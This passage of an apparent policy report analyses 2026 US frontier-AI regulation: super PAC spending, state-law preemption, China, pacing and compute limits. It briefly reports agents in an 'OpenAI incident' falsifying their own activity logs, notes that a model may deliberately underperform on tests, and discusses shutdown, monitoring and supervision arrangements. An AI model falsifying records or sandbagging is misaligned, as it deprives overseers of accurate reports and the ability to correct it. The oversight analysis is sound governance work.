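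Election spending was much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms. Most of the campaigning came from two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates:

- **Leading the Future** wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. It and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife were also among the largest donors.
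- **Public First** wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to its nonprofit arm, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its money on elections, but that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million himself.

Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running in a Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Sledge puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, Leading the Future's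 committees spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who also lost. Across the election cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

The results suggest that money couldn't make opposition to AI rules popular in 2026, but the spending may still have bought influence. Much of the autumn spending went to candidates in safe seats, who were likely to win anyway. Its more likely purpose was therefore to gain goodwill, which may affect committee decisions years later.

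The spending also doesn't fit the simplest theory of capture, in which incumbents unite behind expensive rules to keep rivals out. Leading developers and their executives funded both sides. Some of OpenAI's backers paid to oppose regulation, while Anthropic paid to support it and then circulated a draft bill that many safety advocates considered too weak. Each company may be trying to shape rules around what it already does. Researchers could test this by comparing companies' private drafts and comments with the final regulation, and noting whose requests the agency accepted over public objections. If the agency consistently favoured the largest developers, that would be strong evidence of capture. So would a fall in the number of companies approaching the frontier after a licensing law, if the cost of chips and training hadn't also risen.

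### Do American rules help China?

Leading the Future says part of its mission is to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). This argument depends on the American lead being small enough that domestic rules could erase it.

America's lead over China does seem short. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. On a popular website where people choose between anonymous chatbots, the top American model's advantage over the top Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, according to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*. People's choices depend on a pleasant style as well as ability, so they may understate the gap in ability. But the cybersecurity evaluations that Axios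 reported in June 2026 also suggested that the lead was short.

A 30-day review before release would delay customers' access to a model, but the developer could go on training its next one in the meantime, so the review wouldn't necessarily use up a month of a seven-month lead over China. The delay might even protect the lead a little, because Chinese companies can't train on the answers of a model they can't access. The risk of losing the lead is a much stronger argument against the SAFE AI Act's limits on how fast capabilities may grow, because those limits would slow development itself, and China could catch up if it didn't accept similar ones.

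China also regulates its developers. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The agency had registered 302 such services by the end of 2024. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images and video. In effect, China has required a licence for public chatbots for most of the time its companies were narrowing the gap.

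Chinese developers had to get permission before launching products to the public, and this didn't stop them from catching up. That is evidence against the claim that licensing inevitably makes a country fall behind, though it is weaker than it looks. China's assessments largely concern political content, and the 2023 rules exempt research and products that companies don't offer to the public. Chinese developers might also have advanced faster without these requirements.

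Access to advanced chips probably matters more to the American lead over China than either country's safety rules. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the American ban on exporting advanced chips, and had never been money. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of its chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that he said he had been unaware of it. If large numbers of chips are reaching China, they could shrink the American lead by more than a month's review would.

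To test the race argument, researchers would have to track the gap in several skills and compare it with the dates of new rules and changes in the supply of chips. With so few years of data, they couldn't reliably separate the effect of the rules from the effect of chip supply. Developers' schedules might be more useful, because they would show whether a rule had delayed the start of the next training run or only the sale of the finished model.

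The race also gives both countries a reason to negotiate, because each could accept burdensome rules more easily if the other did too. At a hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Rep. Raja Krishnamoorthi argued that neither American nor Chinese AI should come out "until we know it's safe", according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*.

### From a ban on state laws to none

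Because Congress hadn't acted, the states wrote the first American laws for frontier developers. Since 2025, opponents have tried several times to override those laws, each time more narrowly.

| Measure | State laws it would override | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the 2025 budget bill | Most state rules on AI, for ten years at first and five in a later version | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
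| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly | It set up a task force to challenge state laws in court |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Any that specifically regulate the development of an AI model, for three years | Its sponsors rewrote the frontier provisions |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Those on the catastrophic-risk issues that the Act itself covers | Its sponsors introduced it in the House |
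| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | No stronger state law | Trahan released a summary |

President Trump's December 2025 order also threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous AI laws". But a president can't cancel a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute.

A state's power to regulate frontier AI depends heavily on Congress, as two Supreme Court cases on California pork laws show. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Court let California ban pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were in other states. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), it struck down California's ban on selling meat from pigs too weak to walk, because a federal statute expressly barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses. No federal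 statute expressly bars states from adding their own rules for frontier AI, so a claim that California regulates too much activity in other states would be hard to win.

Reps. Obernolte and Trahan proposed such a statute in June. Their draft would have overridden state rules "specifically regulating the development" of a model, and defined development as what a developer does before deployment. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from Trahan's office, states that the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, with state attorneys general helping to enforce the national version. It states that the draft would also override California's law on summaries of training data and part of its law on watermarks.

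Bullock thinks a court would have gone further. Under *Harris*, judges would probably look at what a state law does and ignore how its drafters described it. A chatbot law written for companies that deploy AI might be preempted if they could comply only by retraining the model. He expects the draft would also have overridden a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material and some of California's privacy rules. He worries more that it would have blocked state laws nobody had written yet, because risks could grow quickly between 2027 and 2029, while the preemption lasted.

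DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft within hours. It also notes that the federal disclosure and audit duties would have expired after three years, as would the preemption of state law. Large developers would have had a year to retain their first licensed verifier, so the public would have given up three years of state protection in exchange for perhaps two years of outside verification.

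The sponsors narrowed the clause over the next seven weeks. According to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the July bill left states free to legislate on child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchases of AI. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, then supported the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, because the bill would have displaced state safeguards on frontier models.

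By December, none of the three main federal bills still preempted stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Dropping preemption may lose votes, because Obernolte had accepted federal oversight in exchange for it.

### One national rule or a federal floor

One argument for a single national rule is that a model trained in California can do harm in every state. The White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. A single rule would also save developers from proving the same thing to several governments and stop California's voters from setting policy for the whole country. Londono thinks experience with other digital technologies shows that a patchwork of state rules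 is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

The federal government can also do things that states can't. Bullock argues that the Commerce Department could set a minimum standard for safety frameworks, which might force xAI to publish a fuller one. Illinois requires outside audits, but he doubts it has the staff to stop developers from choosing the most lenient auditor. The federal government also controls the classified knowledge that some tests need. These are good reasons to create a federal regulator, but they don't by themselves justify barring states from setting stricter requirements.

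A federal floor would set a national minimum and let states go beyond it. Supporters point out that legislatures in California, New York and Illinois passed frontier laws while Congress passed none, and CSIS thinks federal legislators should learn from these laws instead of treating them as an obstacle. A floor also protects the public if Congress sets a weak rule and then ignores the subject for ten years. The drawback is that one large state can in practice set the standard for everybody, since no leading developer is likely to abandon California. If California made a serious mistake, people elsewhere, who can't vote there, would also be harmed.

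Narrow federal preemption might be a reasonable compromise. Congress would override a state rule only if a working federal rule covered the same duty and the federal regulator had begun to enforce it. The July bill came close to meeting the first condition. The second would keep state duties from ending long before federal inspections start.

### Do the state laws conflict?

The three state frontier laws don't seem to conflict in the strict sense of being impossible to obey together. Some states impose duties that others don't, but no state forbids what another requires, so a developer can write one safety framework that satisfies the strictest version of each requirement.

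The state laws overlap in confusing ways. The Future of Privacy Forum gives Illinois's deadline for reporting an incident as 72 hours, while CSIS gives it as 15 days, so even specialists read the bill differently. The disagreement would hardly affect a cautious company, which would report to every state within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives were in danger. California can also accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own, which could reduce duplication.

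Small companies have a better complaint about the patchwork of state laws. States have introduced hundreds of AI bills, and many cover chatbots, hiring software or other products that a ten-person company might sell. But the June draft would have preserved most laws on deployed products. It would have relieved small developers of some duties, such as California's rule on training data summaries, which applies to developers of any size. Much of the benefit, though, would have gone to the companies best able to comply with several states' laws.

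State laws could still come into real conflict. If New York required developers to publish the full results of their biological weapons tests, and Texas banned publication because the results might help an attacker, no company could obey both. Congress could settle the present dispute by asking each developer to list every pair of state requirements it cannot meet together and to report what duplicate requirements cost. If the developers listed no conflicts and reported small costs, the patchwork would be a poor reason to override the states' frontier AI laws. If the list were long, a national rule would be much easier to justify, even to people who want strict regulation.

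### What an international body could add

No state or national government can see all the incidents that matter to it. Australia, for example, learned of the breach of its health-data portal months late. An international body could circulate incident reports between governments, help them agree on common definitions and let countries accept each other's tests. It could start with a few willing countries and no power over any company.

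Setting binding standards would be harder. In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization writes minimum standards and audits how well each country supervises its airlines, but it can't ground a plane. Much of the pressure to comply comes from countries with large markets. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, can stop airlines from adding flights to the United States if their home country fails to meet the standards. Trager and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar system in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An international organisation would certify governments, not companies, and its members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries.

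This works only if the largest markets agree to enforce it, and the United States and China both have leading developers to protect. Governments also already differ on basic matters such as which risks to cover. The European Union's code of practice covers risks to fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation, which no American frontier law does. Governments could start with the dangers that both sets of rules cover, such as biological weapons and loss of control. In a simple trial, several national testing institutes would examine the same model without seeing each other's results. If they reached similar conclusions, one country could reasonably rely on another's tests, and developers would have fewer reviews to wait for.

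## Questions that better technology does not answer

AI safety may come mainly from better technology, as the technology-first argument holds, but somebody would still have to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, who may give models orders, and when to switch one off. Many of the inspections and reports that lawmakers now want would be unnecessary if, by 2030, training reliably gave a model the aims its developer chose, monitoring software detected almost every breach, and defenders repaired flaws faster than attackers found them.

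Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish two kinds of control. *Technical control* means that people can monitor, constrain or stop an AI system. *Institutional control* means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. A hospital with a working fire alarm that nobody on the night shift is allowed to set off has technical control but lacks institutional control. Institutional control depends on technical control, because an order to stop is useless if nobody can stop the system, but technical control doesn't guarantee that anyone will give the order.

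### How safe is safe enough

Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small", though never zero. How small they should be isn't a technical question. Suppose a developer could release a medical model today with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, or spend six months on safeguards and cut the chance to 1 in 10,000. Engineers may be able to estimate both numbers, but the estimates don't settle whether a patient who will die within six months should have to wait, or whether everyone else should bear an extra 9 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe for her sake. If the developer decides, its shareholders gain from the early release while strangers bear most of the risk.

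American nuclear regulators made a similar choice in picking one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years as a benchmark. Engineers can calculate whether a reactor meets the benchmark, but not what the benchmark should be. People with similar knowledge can also choose differently. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risks. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment stress-testing, stayed, although Rosenbacke and colleagues report that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%.

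Better tests would narrow the disagreement about who must prove what, but wouldn't end it. If a model behaves safely in 3,000 independent trials, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 trials. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million at the same confidence would take about 3 million clean trials. Given the same 3,000 trials, an accelerationist would ask for evidence of danger, while a safety advocate would ask for evidence about failures too rare for those trials to reveal. They disagree about which side should lose when the data are inconclusive.

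Rep. Celeste Maloy, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, said in a release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. If technology made safety cheaper to demonstrate, developers would find it harder to complain that this burden was unreasonable.

### Whose instructions an obedient model follows

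In September 2026 Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct that forbids its models to resist correction or shutdown, expand their scope without authorisation, adopt goals nobody gave them, or hide their reasoning from human auditors. Anthropic's published rules also forbid its models to resist shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues think this is the right rule for models, but point out that it leaves open who has the power to shut them down.

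"Authorisation" raises the same problem. A model can check that an order came from an authorised person only after somebody has decided who is authorised. Somebody also has to decide what the model should do when its developer, its customer and a government want different things.

Success in alignment would make the misuse of AI by the people who control it more serious. A model that ignores orders at random is a poor tool for fraud or repression, but a reliably obedient one would delete evidence for a manager or track the government's critics for an official. People who commit large crimes have usually needed helpers, some of whom refuse or talk to journalists, and obedient models could replace those helpers.

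Developers can train models to refuse certain orders, even from the company's own managers, but then whoever writes the list of refusals holds the power. Competition between developers would limit what any one company could do with that power, but it would do much less to restrain a government that could compel all of them.

### Who can stop the work, and who answers for letting it run

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three questions for everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI, with a measure for each.

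| Question | Measure | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes? | A record names the person behind each consequential decision and preserves any challenge made beforehand | Staff log objections only after the decision |
| Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? | A supervisor works inside the developer, draws pay from a common fund and can stop certain actions | The list of actions is so narrow that the supervisor can never use the power |
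| What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? | The developer publishes how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it | The developer starts the first clock late, or the team finishes on time without understanding the model |

The supervisor's authority would cover a short, published list of actions, which might include starting a training run above a set amount of computing, releasing a model above a set level of ability, or letting agents work outside a test environment. That authority goes well beyond the role of the embedded evaluators that Anthropic promised in September, who get an employee's access but cannot stop anything. A disagreement would go first to a named senior person at the developer, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

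Every AI agent would also need a named owner, a one-line purpose and an expiry date. A separate system would have to log what each agent did, because the agents in the OpenAI incident falsified their own activity logs.

The power to stop work has little effect if the person who holds it is afraid to use it. The Swiss financial regulator expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its broad powers over the bank, but it never used the strongest ones before the bank collapsed in 2023. An official who halts a profitable model faces an angry company the next morning, but may never have to explain letting a dangerous one run. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose recording and reviewing the supervisor's decisions not to act. After an accident, reviewers would ask whether the person responsible had disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing. They wouldn't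 blame someone merely because a reasonable decision turned out badly.

Nobody has tried this proposal at a frontier developer. The older mechanisms it draws on all dealt with things that change much more slowly than frontier AI. Three of the paper's four writers work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in its adoption.

For now they ask developers only to publish their arrangements and their two times, which one company could do alone and cheaply. Giving a supervisor real power would first require a contract or a law, and whether such a supervisor would help is a separate question.

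### Who watches the supervisor

A body that can halt the most valuable work in an industry needs oversight, and so does any body that oversees it. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that there is "no last checker, only the next one". They would divide the power to limit the damage any one body could do. The supervisor could impose a short emergency stop, but only the independent body could extend it, and the developer would have the right to a fast appeal. Supervisors would serve fixed terms and have to wait before taking a job at a developer they had inspected. The independent body would publish its funding, decisions and mistakes, and would dissolve if nobody used it.

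Oversight can also be circular, with no institution at the top. Courts can overturn a regulator's orders, legislators can cut its budget, and voters can replace the legislators. But this works badly if they all rely on the same source of information. If a regulator used a developer's own model to search that developer's logs, and the court's expert witness had helped build the model, one blind spot could cause both checks to fail. Better monitoring tools would strengthen each check but would not make them independent of one another.

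### When building outruns checking

Pace is probably the hardest of these decisions, because AI now does much of the work of building AI. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly for this reason. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, defines pacing the frontier as moderating when developers in a country build AIs above a chosen level of ability.

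If a developer takes three months to build each model and its one outside team takes four months to check it, the fourth model is ready at month 12 but isn't checked until month 19, when the developer has already built two more. If AI doubles the speed of both jobs, the eighth model is ready at month 12 and checked five and a half months later, when the developer has built three more. Faster checking doesn't help if building speeds up just as much. A second team would clear the backlog, so the problem is partly one of money and willingness to wait.

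Rosenbacke and colleagues call unfinished checking "review debt". They want each developer to announce in advance which checks it must complete before taking the next step. They don't treat the ratio of the two times as a measure of safety, because a long review can still be a bad one.

Amodei's other reason for slowing down was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023, when researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones they had. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Pacing is therefore partly a technology-first policy, since its purpose is to give the technology time to work.

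Demis Hassabis endorsed the direction of Amodei's plan but said the details needed work. Amodei's only firm commitment, which Sam Altman matched, was to admit embedded evaluators. Neither promised to slow down by any particular amount. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to leaving the decision with Amodei at all, because his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that kept every developer in its current place would benefit the leader.

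In November Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better security for its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

As an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). For legislation, Amodei suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen.

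For the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. A waiting period would do more if developers applied it to each new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's forecasting model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

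| Wait before using a new model in AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The total delay can exceed a single wait because the wait recurs with each new model, but it is limited because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland's figures are medians of very wide ranges, and the two analyses aren't independent, because both rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling. Lifland also assumed, generously, that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Even then, a 60-day wait would cause a total delay of about four months,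 well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI race to driving a car at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the car to stop. He first read the September essay as an offer to slow to about 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 is closer.

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He and his critics could both be right, since a short delay can erase much of one company's lead and still give the world only a few extra days to prepare. That is a good reason to want a rule that binds all the developers at once.

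### Measuring and enforcing a speed limit

Of the three federal bills that Hashim and colleagues compare, only the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to keep within limits on how fast capabilities grow. In their November announcement, released by the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the sponsors promoted safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency powers, but didn't mention growth limits. Rep. Don Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text. Whatever the final wording, CAISI would have to decide what to measure.

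Computing power is the easiest to count. Lifland favours capping the computing power that companies use for AI research, and inspectors could check compliance against records of chips and electricity. But researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. If efficiency doubled every year, a company under a constant cap could run the equivalent of eight times as many experiments after three years. Inspectors would also have to distinguish computing used for research from computing used to serve customers.

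Capability tests are closer to what people worry about, but they have no natural scale. A rise from 40% to 50% on a test may be a smaller advance than a rise from 90% to 95%, and a model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly. A waiting period requires only tracking dates and defining what counts as a new model. Amodei's suggested rule would cover models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could try to avoid it by releasing many small updates instead of one large one.

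Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows a method from bank regulators, who can make banks hold more capital when credit grows unusually fast. For each model that a developer uses internally, Mehta would calculate:

effective compute at risk = *C* × *A* × *R*

Here *C* is the computation used in training, *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* is its reach, meaning the share of other systems and users it could affect. Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1. A model trained with 10^27 operations, with autonomy of 0.5 and reach of 0.2, scores 10^26. If the developer connects it to many more systems and its reach rises to 0.8, the score quadruples, though the model hasn't changed.

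A regulator would watch how fast the total rose across the leading developers, along with test results and other signs of a surge. It could then require more audits, tighter isolation or slower deployment. It would have to respond publicly to the index, but it could decide how much to tighten controls.

One weakness is that Mehta scores autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems so far. If every leading model became twice as autonomous at once, their autonomy scores would stay the same, and only the test results might reveal the change. Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary pilot, which could expose such problems before any company's business depended on the scores.

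Limits on which models researchers use, and when, would be much easier to enforce than limits on the purpose of their research. Embedded evaluators could read the logs to see which models researchers had used, and software could block access to a new model until its waiting period ended. Anthropic's trial covers research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", but a faster way to run experiments helps both safety and capability research. A ban on all internal use except testing would be simpler to check, but it would also deny alignment researchers their best tool.

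An American limit also wouldn't bind Chinese developers. If they didn't slow down, a four-month delay would use up more than half of the seven-month lead that Epoch AI estimated. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to allow more time for negotiations. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

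Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto missile sites. But an inspector can recognise a missile much more easily than a forbidden experiment running on ordinary chips.

### Markets, courts and better instruments

Accelerationists can fairly reply that markets and courts are institutions too. Customers can leave a careless developer, and juries already decide what counts as reasonable care. Amodei thinks competition can also spread good habits. He writes that rival companies become much more interested in a responsible practice when new recruits tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) accepts this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but argues that Anthropic also draws others into racing towards superintelligence.

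Both men want to keep liability law but think it can't ensure safety on its own. The accelerationist reply still narrows the dispute to which institution should deal with which harms.

Technology can also make a rule enforceable, as radar did for speed limits. Chips that recorded how much computing they had done, or logs that nobody could secretly alter, would let a small agency check compliance with a cap on computing that might otherwise need hundreds of inspectors. In July, AI company employees signed a statement on pacing which said that the world lacked both the technical and the governance tools, according to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter. People who expect safety to come from technology have good reason to build these tools, but the tools don't determine what the cap should be.

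Institutional proposals depend on technology in turn. Rosenbacke and colleagues assume that containment, monitoring and shutdown work, because a named person can't stop what she can't see. They also leave open how to measure danger. Mehta suggests counting the hours that experts have spent attacking a model, with more weight for independent experts and fuller access. For equally independent experts, an hour with full access to the weights would count five times as much as an hour spent only asking the model questions. This measures effort, and Mehta acknowledges that a heavily tested model can still be dangerous.

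Officials with the power to block a model would therefore have to make contested judgements, which Lifland considers unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. He would still give them that power because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work in the public's interest.
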